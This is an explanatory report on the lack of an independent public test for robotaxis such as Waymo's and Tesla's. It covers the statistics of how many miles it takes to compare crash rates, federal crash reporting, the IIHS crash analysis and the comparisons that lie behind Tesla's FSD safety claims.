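# Independent testing of self-driving cars: why there is no public yardstick and what has been proposed

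## What a public test would need, and what developers publish instead

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and watch the road in place of a human driver. After decades of research, such cars now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities with nobody in the driver's seat, in services called robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla run competing robotaxi services in Austin, Texas. Passengers and the city may well want to know which drives better, but they can't look it up because no outside body puts both systems through the same test and publishes the results.

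Cities need to know about more than crashes. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, described Waymo cars that had held up emergency crews, made large traffic jams worse and driven through construction zones. Maxwell also described a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would set standard procedures for encounters with emergency crews. An official could learn about some of Waymo's failures from this article, but not whether Tesla's cars would have done any better in the same situations.

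Without a public test, people compare whatever numbers they have. In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote of the race with Waymo in Austin, "It was never a real contest." He was replying to a chart from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects mileage from the companies' own reports. The chart showed only how much each company drove, and Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, traced its two figures to different periods. Tesla's was 438,000 driverless miles in the week ending October 18, its latest and best. Waymo's was 406,000 miles, a weekly average for April through June, because Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends. Across all markets, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week.

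### Who runs robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo has the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even simple facts about the service vary by source. When Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counted 14 cities in total, while Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also noted that Waymo doesn't disclose its exact fleet sizes, so Bloomberg estimated them city by city. California's Public Utilities Commission releases firmer data, which show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

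Tesla is smaller and growing fast. In mid-November, Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered, though the Chinese technology site IT之家 cautioned in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that registration does not mean a car has begun to carry passengers. About half of those Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the Cybercab operated only in Austin and Dallas at the start of December, with Miami to follow on December 10. Amazon's Zoox also has a purpose-built robotaxi and opened to the public in Las Vegas in 2025.

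The best-known Chinese operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Farrah (*Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026) told the US Senate in February that Baidu ran about 1,700 vehicles, Pony.ai provided over 26,000 trips a week, and WeRide held licenses in five countries. Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla. Several of his sources on China date from 2024 and 2025, so these fleets have probably grown since.

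### Why two systems are hard to compare

Part of the trouble is that "self-driving" can refer to different levels of automation. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times. At Level 3, it needs a human only in particular situations. At Level 4, it drives without a human driver within a defined set of conditions; the standard example is a robotaxi with an empty front seat. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the whole driving task at Level 3 and above an automated driving system (ADS).

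A Level 2 car's crash record reflects the driving of both the software and the person supervising it. When the car avoids a crash, the software may have prevented it or the person may have braked in time, and the mileage does not show which. Level 2 figures are therefore not directly comparable with Level 4 figures, which describe software driving without a person's help. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse in Tesla's case, because it sells Level 2 software to car owners and also runs robotaxis, some with a safety monitor on board and some without.

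Even two Level 4 systems may perform different driving tasks. Each drives only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds and weather for which its developer built it. One fleet may use freeways and another may not. Developers also change these domains, so crash rates from before and after a change describe different tasks. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five markets, all to open within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Earlier that year, it suspended freeway driving after its cars went through construction zones at speed (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

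A developer that limits its cars to a narrow domain, keeping them off the roads they handle badly, is behaving responsibly, and its record improves as a result. But this makes it hard to compare systems with different domains. An examiner can test two systems only where their domains overlap, ignoring everything that one can do and the other cannot, or test each in its own domain and get scores that measure different things.

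Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars that get stuck. In remote assistance, the worker gives advice, such as which lane to take around an obstruction, while the software drives. In remote driving, the worker steers, so the car is not driving itself at that moment. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and used them to question whether Tesla's robotaxis are Level 4. Five cases are too few to settle that, and crash reports don't show how often staff help on trips without a crash. But the concern is fair, because a car that needs help every ten miles can have the same headline mileage and clean record as one that needs it every thousand.

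### Four requirements

A public test for self-driving cars would need a common task, a common measure, an examiner other than the developer, and published results.

A common task means that both systems face the same situations, or at least a mix of roads, traffic and weather similar enough that neither has an easier test. Otherwise, one system may score better only because it drove on quieter streets.

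A common measure requires every company to count the same events and divide by the same unit. "Incident" may mean any scrape or only a crash that fires an airbag, and the divisor may be miles, trips or hours. Hubbard found that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. A rate per mile and a rate per passenger trip could therefore rank two companies differently, even if both reported honestly.

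The examiner should choose the test cases, run them and write up the outcome. If the developer does any of these, the result is open to doubt even when nobody cheats. A developer that knows the cases in advance will tune its software to them, and one that chooses the cases will tend to choose ones it has already thought about.

The published results have to include the failures and the test method as well as the score. They also have to identify the software version, because developers change their software often and a result for one version may not hold for a later one.

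Candidates for a human driver's license perform much the same maneuvers, an official scores them on the same sheet, and the license shows anyone who asks that they passed. The test does not need to rank drivers. Axios pointed out in *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) that automated vehicles face no equivalent test, so each developer decides for itself when its technology is safe enough to deploy.

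### What the companies put out

Developers most often publish mileage totals. Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 50.7 million in the second quarter, according to Lambert. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles for its robotaxis. Kothari noted that the company did not make clear whether the total included supervised miles. In July, Tesla had put its unsupervised total at a little over 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). To reach 10 million unsupervised miles nineteen weeks later, the fleet would have had to average about 506,000 miles a week, nearly as many as in its best week up to mid-October. Either mileage grew very steeply in November or the figure includes supervised miles, and an outsider cannot tell which.

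A mileage total meets only one of the four requirements, publication. It measures how far the cars have driven rather than how well they drive. It becomes informative as the denominator of a rate, once people agree on which events to count.

Both companies also publish safety reports, Waymo in a quarterly data hub and Tesla in a weekly robotaxi report. These reports do supply a numerator, but each company chooses its own categories and timetable. In July, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents", using its own threshold for "notable". To compare that claim with a Waymo figure, a reader would first have to find out what Tesla had left out.

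The companies' own studies are more careful, and the best of them describe their method in full. However, they compare the company's cars with human drivers, as in Waymo's review of 56.7 million miles, which found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. That comparison is very useful to a city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis, but it doesn't help the passenger in Austin who has already decided to take one and wants to know which. The studies meet the requirement of publication and go some way toward a usable measure, though no rival has been tested on the same task and each company is evaluating itself.

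Demonstration rides let a journalist, an investor or a mayor watch the car drive, but the developer chooses the route, the hour and the software, and one ride is a tiny sample. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress about an example from his own career, a research car that drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995 with hands off the steering wheel for 98 percent of the way. He estimated that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2 percent. Somebody who rode in that car for an hour could easily have thought the problem was nearly solved.

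In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency for vehicle safety, invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering twelve points, stressing that this was voluntary. Some months later only Waymo had published one, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. John Simpson, who ran the group's technology project, said that Waymo's assessment "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment".

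Other companies followed. By the spring of 2019, Axios found, Aurora had filed a report with NHTSA that explained its heavy use of simulation, and Argo AI had posted an account of its testing that included how it trained its safety drivers. These documents hardly made it easier to compare the companies, because each company wrote about what it considered its strength. NHTSA had asked them to describe their approach but had not given them a test to run or a score to report.

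### Why the gap persists

American law does not require anything stricter. Many countries require an authority to approve a new model before anyone can sell it, and the new United Nations rules extend that approach to automated driving. In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet them, and the agency checks compliance afterwards (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

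Tesla, for example, put its first few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting federal safety standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day. In NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), officials said they would examine the technical data behind the certification and how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to a car without pedals, a steering wheel or mirrors. They sent Tesla 21 questions. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information. Zoox had asked NHTSA for permission instead of self-certifying, and received it in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

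The dispute concerns equipment, so even if Tesla had published every page, readers would have learned why a car may lack a brake pedal, and little or nothing about how it behaves when a school bus stops ahead. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that the federal standards do not cover the safety of what he calls the "computer driver", and they still do not. NHTSA began eight rulemakings in the year to September 2026, and those that Xinhua listed deal with brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. States have not filled this gap either. In California, which Axios called a leader in the field, a manufacturer only had to certify that it had done its own validation tests and was satisfied with the results. Farrah, who speaks for the industry and disagrees with Koopman on many points, also calls the federal situation a "void".

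NHTSA now plans a rule on how self-driving cars drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would seek comment on "behavioral competencies", driving skills that an examiner can test one at a time, and on tests to measure them. The agency aims to issue a final rule by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029, according to Claims Journal. An entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, on the Office of Management and Budget's website, calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and for metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

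Such a rule could supply a common task and a common measure, which would be a large step, but it might not supply everything else a public test needs. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", and under self-certification the manufacturer would also vouch for the result. A pass mark also doesn't rank the vehicles that pass. If Waymo and Tesla both passed, the passenger in Austin would know that both were acceptable, but not which was better.

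Commercial incentives push the same way as the law. A developer that is behind gains nothing by proving it. If it publishes nothing, customers cannot infer that it is behind, because without a common measure they do not know what a good result looks like. The leader can advertise the numbers on which it leads and has no need for an independent test that might cover others. Koopman told Congress that companies had shown they would be "as opaque as possible about reliability and safety". He also warned that the need to meet milestones and win the next round of funding gave them a huge incentive to cut corners on safety.

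Investors probably see more than the public does. In *There's no driving test for self-driving cars* (Wood, 2020), the transport reporter Jack Stewart supposed that the firms that had just invested $2.25 billion in Waymo had first closely examined how well its software performed. If he was right, the industry can assess a driving system well enough when money depends on it, but there is no assessment that the public can read.

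Developers object, with some justification, that a crude common measure can mislead people more than no measure. Their main example is California's count of disengagements, the occasions when a test car switches from automated to manual driving, which companies called inaccurate and misleading. Stewart explained that a company might try out a new and buggy version of its software in California, near its headquarters, while a mature version ran smoothly in Arizona, where it did not have to file such reports. The California count would then make a good service look bad. The same worry applies to any test that regulators set too early. Engineers would work toward the test, perhaps at the expense of rarer dangers that it left out, and a company with an unusual but sound design might lose a year satisfying an examiner.

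This is a strong argument against a bad test and against treating a first attempt as final, but a much weaker one against having any test. The problem with the Californian count was that companies were doing different things when they produced it and had different policies on when to take over. A common task with an outside examiner is meant to remove those differences. The word "premature" also fits less well now than it did when Stewart spoke in March 2020. Waymo's paid service was then a very limited trial around Phoenix, but by the autumn of 2026 it was giving about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California alone.

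## How many miles it takes to tell two systems apart

Even if NHTSA could order Waymo and Tesla to drive the same streets in the same weather and report every crash in the same way, the passenger in Austin might still wait years for an answer. Crashes are rare, and a count of rare events depends heavily on luck. A fleet that goes a million miles without a crash may be very safe, or it may be ordinary and lucky. The number of miles needed to rule out luck can be calculated by hand.

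### Proving safety with a clean record

Analysts usually start by treating crashes as a Poisson process, meaning that they happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of r per mile. Over m miles, a fleet would then have rm crashes on average, and its chance of having none is e^(−rm).

A fleet that drives just far enough to expect one crash still has a 37 percent chance of having none, so a clean record over that distance proves little. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) contains a formal proof that 1/p samples are too few to reliably tell a system with accident probability p from one that never has an accident.

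To claim with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's true rate is below r events per mile, a tester needs a distance of m miles that a fleet with rate r would complete without an event only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives rm = ln 20, or about 3. The fleet therefore has to drive about 3/r miles without an event, which is three times the average distance between events at rate r. For 99 percent confidence, the multiplier is about 4.6.

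American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

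The American death rate has hardly changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), put it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles. (NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gave 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million, but a single quarter is not a reliable basis.) Waymo had almost reached 272 million by the end of June, and in late October its parent company's chief executive said it had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo now drives 272 million miles in about sixteen months, a distance that looked out of reach in 2016.

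The 3/r bound applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 430 million miles, and with two to about 570 million, regardless of who was at fault. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, found no fatal crash in the federal reports through December 2024, but Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles by then. Waymo now groups deaths with serious injuries in its published results because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

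The choice of r also matters. The national rate counts people killed on every kind of road, including freeways and country roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data for ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that comes to about six involvements. Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence if it had at most one, but with two, luck would remain a plausible explanation.

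Waymo also drove most of these miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence on deaths is arriving years after the decision to let the cars drive without anyone at the wheel. A new company today is in roughly the same position as Google in 2016.

Comparisons based on more common events need fewer miles. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. Waymo's studies have likewise moved from frequent events to rare ones. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, by company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), reported a crash rate 55 percent below that of human drivers. The result on serious injuries came at 56.7 million miles, and Waymo has not yet reported one on deaths.

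No real fleet has a perfect record, and allowing for failures makes the required distances much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Waymo would take about 56 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. Showing a 5 percent improvement would take what Kalra and Paddock called an "almost ludicrous" 215 billion miles.

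*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a Bayesian method that can reduce the miles needed by combining road results with confidence in the design before testing. If a tester starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough, rather than 275 million. Such confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. The method is sound, but its result depends on the 90 percent figure. The developer has most of the evidence for that figure, and a rival or a sceptical city official has no obvious reason to accept it.

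### Comparing two developers

A big advantage of comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that the human crash rate is known quite precisely, because people drive so much. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the robotaxis' rate. When two developers are compared, both rates are uncertain.

Say that the two fleets have true rates of a and b crashes per million miles, and that each drives m million miles. The gap between their measured rates will be a − b on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √((a + b)/m). For a test with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. Squaring 2.8 and solving for m gives

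m = 7.84(a + b)/(a − b)².

The formula is standard in medicine. *Sample Size Rates* takes it from a manual for tropical disease field trials, where researchers use it to calculate how many people to follow, and for how long, to see whether a treatment reduces infections.

The table applies it to three pairs of rates. The first pair, 1.28 and 4.06, comes from Teoh and colleagues, who found these rates for Waymo and for human drivers. They are used here as if they belonged to two developers. The times are calculated assuming that Waymo drives 3.9 million miles a week and Tesla 558,000.

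| Crashes per million miles | Miles each fleet needs | Expected crashes | Time at Waymo's pace | Time at Tesla's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 and 4.06 | about 5 million | 7 and 22 | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 1.28 and 2.56 | about 18 million | 24 and 47 | 5 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 1.28 and 1.50 | about 450 million | 576 and 675 | 2.2 years | 15 years |

If two developers report honestly, a threefold difference in their crash rates soon becomes apparent, and even a twofold difference shows up within a year. But the last pair is probably closer to what passengers will face once several companies have competent systems. A fleet with a rate of 1.50 has 17 percent more crashes than one with 1.28. That difference is worth knowing, but establishing it takes 450 million miles from each fleet. Even if Tesla's 10 million miles were all unsupervised, they would be enough to detect the threefold difference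 but only a little over half of what the twofold difference requires.

The formula assumes that both fleets have driven the same distance. When one has driven far less, most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the smaller fleet's record, so Waymo's much larger mileage is of limited help. Even if Waymo's rate of 1.28 were known perfectly, a rival with a rate of 1.50 would have to drive about 240 million miles of its own before the two could be told apart.

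The comparison also gets harder as the cars get safer. If both developers halve their crash rates, it takes twice as many miles to tell them apart, even though the ratio between the rates is unchanged. Comparing death rates is impractical, because each fleet would have to drive about 4.3 billion miles to distinguish one with the national death rate from one with half that rate.

### Software that changes during the count

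These calculations assume that each fleet has one fixed crash rate, but a robotaxi may get new software several times before anyone has counted enough crashes to judge the old version. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's technology may have changed since its cars drove many of the miles being counted.

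Even a one-third drop in a crash rate can be hard to confirm. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo had 16 crashes in 2023, a rate of 1.75 per million miles, and 47 in 2024, a rate of 1.18. With only 16 crashes in the first year, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance with no change in the software. To confirm the drop, Waymo would have needed about 70 million miles at each rate, more than it drove in both years together.

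Waymo deals with this by pooling all its driverless miles, whichever software the cars were running. It argues that splitting the data by release would reduce its statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, and that researchers have long pooled data on other safety technology, such as automatic brakes from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's cars have reduced crashes so far, but it is less useful to someone choosing a ride tonight, because the pooled rate averages many software versions, most of them retired.

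Pooling can also hide a bad update. If a new release doubled the crash rate from 1.28 to 2.56 per million miles, a company that knew its old rate exactly would need about 12 million miles to be reasonably sure the rate had risen. Waymo drives that far in three weeks, during which its cars would have about 31 crashes instead of 16. A company with Tesla's mileage would need more than five months. Developers therefore have to check new software by other means before releasing it, and an outside examiner who had only crash counts would learn of the problem late.

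### Different roads and shared faults

The formula also works only if both fleets drive on similar roads. In Waymo's figures, human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Two identical systems, one in each city, could therefore have very different records. Analysts can adjust for this, but they would need a very accurate adjustment to rank systems whose rates are 17 percent apart. More driving reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to differences in roads, so analysts would become more confident in an answer that may be wrong.

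The assumption that crashes are independent is probably the hardest to defend for robotaxis. Cars running the same software may all misread a road sign in the same way, while a human driver's mistake usually stays in one car. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Sataua reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days later, citing this and a separate incident in which a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. This was its second such pause of the year, despite the corrections it had made after the first.

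If faults like this cause crashes in batches, the crash count contains less information than it seems to. If crashes always came in threes, for example, a total of 30 would represent only ten independent events, and every distance in the table would triple. Real faults are less regular, so there is no standard multiplier. A long clean record is also weak evidence against a fault that a new software update introduces to thousands of cars at once.

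The Burlingame incident did not add to Waymo's crash rate because, according to the company, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Regulators still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". They could act on what three cars did in one night, without waiting for the crash rate to change.

A developer whose cars are much safer than human drivers may be able to show it in a few million miles, at least for ordinary crashes. Showing that they are slightly safer than another good developer's cars can take hundreds of millions of miles, and by then both developers will have changed their software. Engineers and regulators therefore look for faster substitutes, such as counts of events more frequent than crashes, driving tests on chosen situations, and simulations in which dangerous moments come up more often than on the road. A substitute is only useful if systems that do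 well on it also crash less, and crash records are the only way to check that.

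## Crash records compared with human driving

To find out whether robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, researchers compare the two groups' crashes per mile. But the crash counts come from very different records. Robotaxi companies have had to report even scraped bumpers to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report such minor crashes to anyone. Depending on how researchers handle that difference, the same Waymo cars can appear to crash almost twice as often as people or less than a third as often.

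### The federal crash reports

Robotaxi crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation since 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a person took over at the last moment.

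The company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For cars with an ADS, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed a tow. A less serious ADS crash goes into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash. Makers of Level 2 systems don't have to report these less serious crashes.

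NHTSA collects the reports to spot defects. Its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and not currently a program for normalized comparisons, which would account for how far each fleet drives. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

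### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published the most detailed outside attempt to turn these reports into a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues started with the 1,692 reports that companies had filed on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates as new reports and sometimes two companies reported the same crash, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise did. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

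The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. But they kept crashes in which a safety driver took control at the last moment to avoid an impact. They also dropped two incidents because the companies' written descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

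Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives a rate of 7.4 incidents per million miles, compared with 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police, and most of the 372 incidents were too minor for a police report.

To make the two counts comparable, the three researchers read every narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. A dollar threshold would have counted too many minor robotaxi crashes, because a light bump can break an expensive sensor and leave the car unable to drive. They instead considered the kind of impact, the damage, any injuries and the likely reason for a tow. They always counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, and they judged a police report unlikely if someone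 had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. These 159 crashes were 22 percent of the 736. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. Nobody was at the wheel in 64 of Waymo's 89.

For human drivers, the researchers used police records from the urban areas where Waymo operated and federal estimates of the miles people drove there. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

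| Urban area | Driverless Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60 and 75 percent. The estimate also depends on which incidents the researchers counted after reading the narratives. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent below the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match human drivers, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out. An error that large is unlikely, because the companies' reports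 mentioned police involvement in only 16 percent of the rejected cases, compared with 68 percent of the definite ones.

Austin is the exception only because Waymo had barely started there, with two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles. One fewer crash would have made its rate about half the human rate. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and according to its own figures, its injury crash rate there is 84 percent below the human rate.

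The 35 percent figure for San Francisco probably understates the difference, because Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas.

Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49. The Waymo figure is based on 14 crashes and leaves out seven others whose severity was unknown. Even if all seven had injured someone, Waymo's rate would still have been 72 percent lower. The comparison is also complicated by the fact that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

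Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Two of the 64 were two-car crashes in which a Waymo rear-ended the other vehicle, a rate 91 percent lower than for human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, which was 40 percent below the human rate, but with so few crashes that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the researchers can't keep doing this

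The study covers crashes up to December 2024 and came out 19 months later. By then, Waymo had driven more than five times as many miles as the study covered. Another analysis of the same federal data covered only six more months but included nearly 50 percent more incidents. Three people can read 977 narratives, but not the number that a fleet growing this fast will produce, and Teoh and colleagues call the method "unsustainable".

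The narratives are also a poor source. Nearly all contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. A phrase such as "sustained minor damage" might describe a scratch or a crumpled door. The researchers want NHTSA to mark the main report for each crash, use standard codes for damage and crash type, and record whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. Anyone could then download the data and immediately calculate a rate, as they already can with other federal crash databases. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that until then, the system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

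### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's researchers avoid much of the problem by limiting their headline results to crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are easier to identify in both company reports and police records. For serious injuries and deaths, they request the police report and use its classification.

Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had about 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 82 percent fewer. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off. They had three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 estimated for human drivers. These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

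The results have hardly changed as the fleet has grown. In its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists. The latest figures are 93 and 86 percent, though they are not fully independent of the earlier ones because about a fifth of the miles are the same. The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with the 169 human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

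Two adjustments to the human rate raise these percentages. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo increases the human rate to include them. Without that increase, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

Together with differences in the areas and years covered, these choices can greatly change the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's own rate also differs, at 0.67 on its data hub and 0.31 in the IIHS study, because Waymo counts any alleged injury. Across all cities, though, the two methods give nearly the same reduction, 82 percent and 81 percent. This agreement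 is good evidence that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but because the underlying rates differ so much, one company's rate from one method can't be fairly compared with another company's rate from the other.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known safety figures describe Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 software it sells to car owners. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. That would be about one-eighth the rate, and Tesla has billions of miles of driving to base it on.

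However, Tesla counts different crashes for its own cars than for the American average it compares them with. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but had taken the average from federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which were too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla was then claiming a tenfold advantage for FSD and its simpler Autopilot system together. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the advantage using airbag crashes for both and got about threefold.

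Tesla defends its choice by saying that, of the federal databases, this one contains the crashes closest in severity to its own major collisions. That may be true of the database as a whole, but Reuters pointed out that it also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have made the direct comparison.

The comparison also covers different kinds of driving. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and research shows that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla gives separate figures for highways and other roads, but federal data do not divide crashes in the same way. Tesla therefore estimated the American average for each kind of road partly from the pattern among Teslas that people drove themselves.

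Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, the crash falls within NHTSA's window, but Tesla leaves it out of its FSD crash rate.

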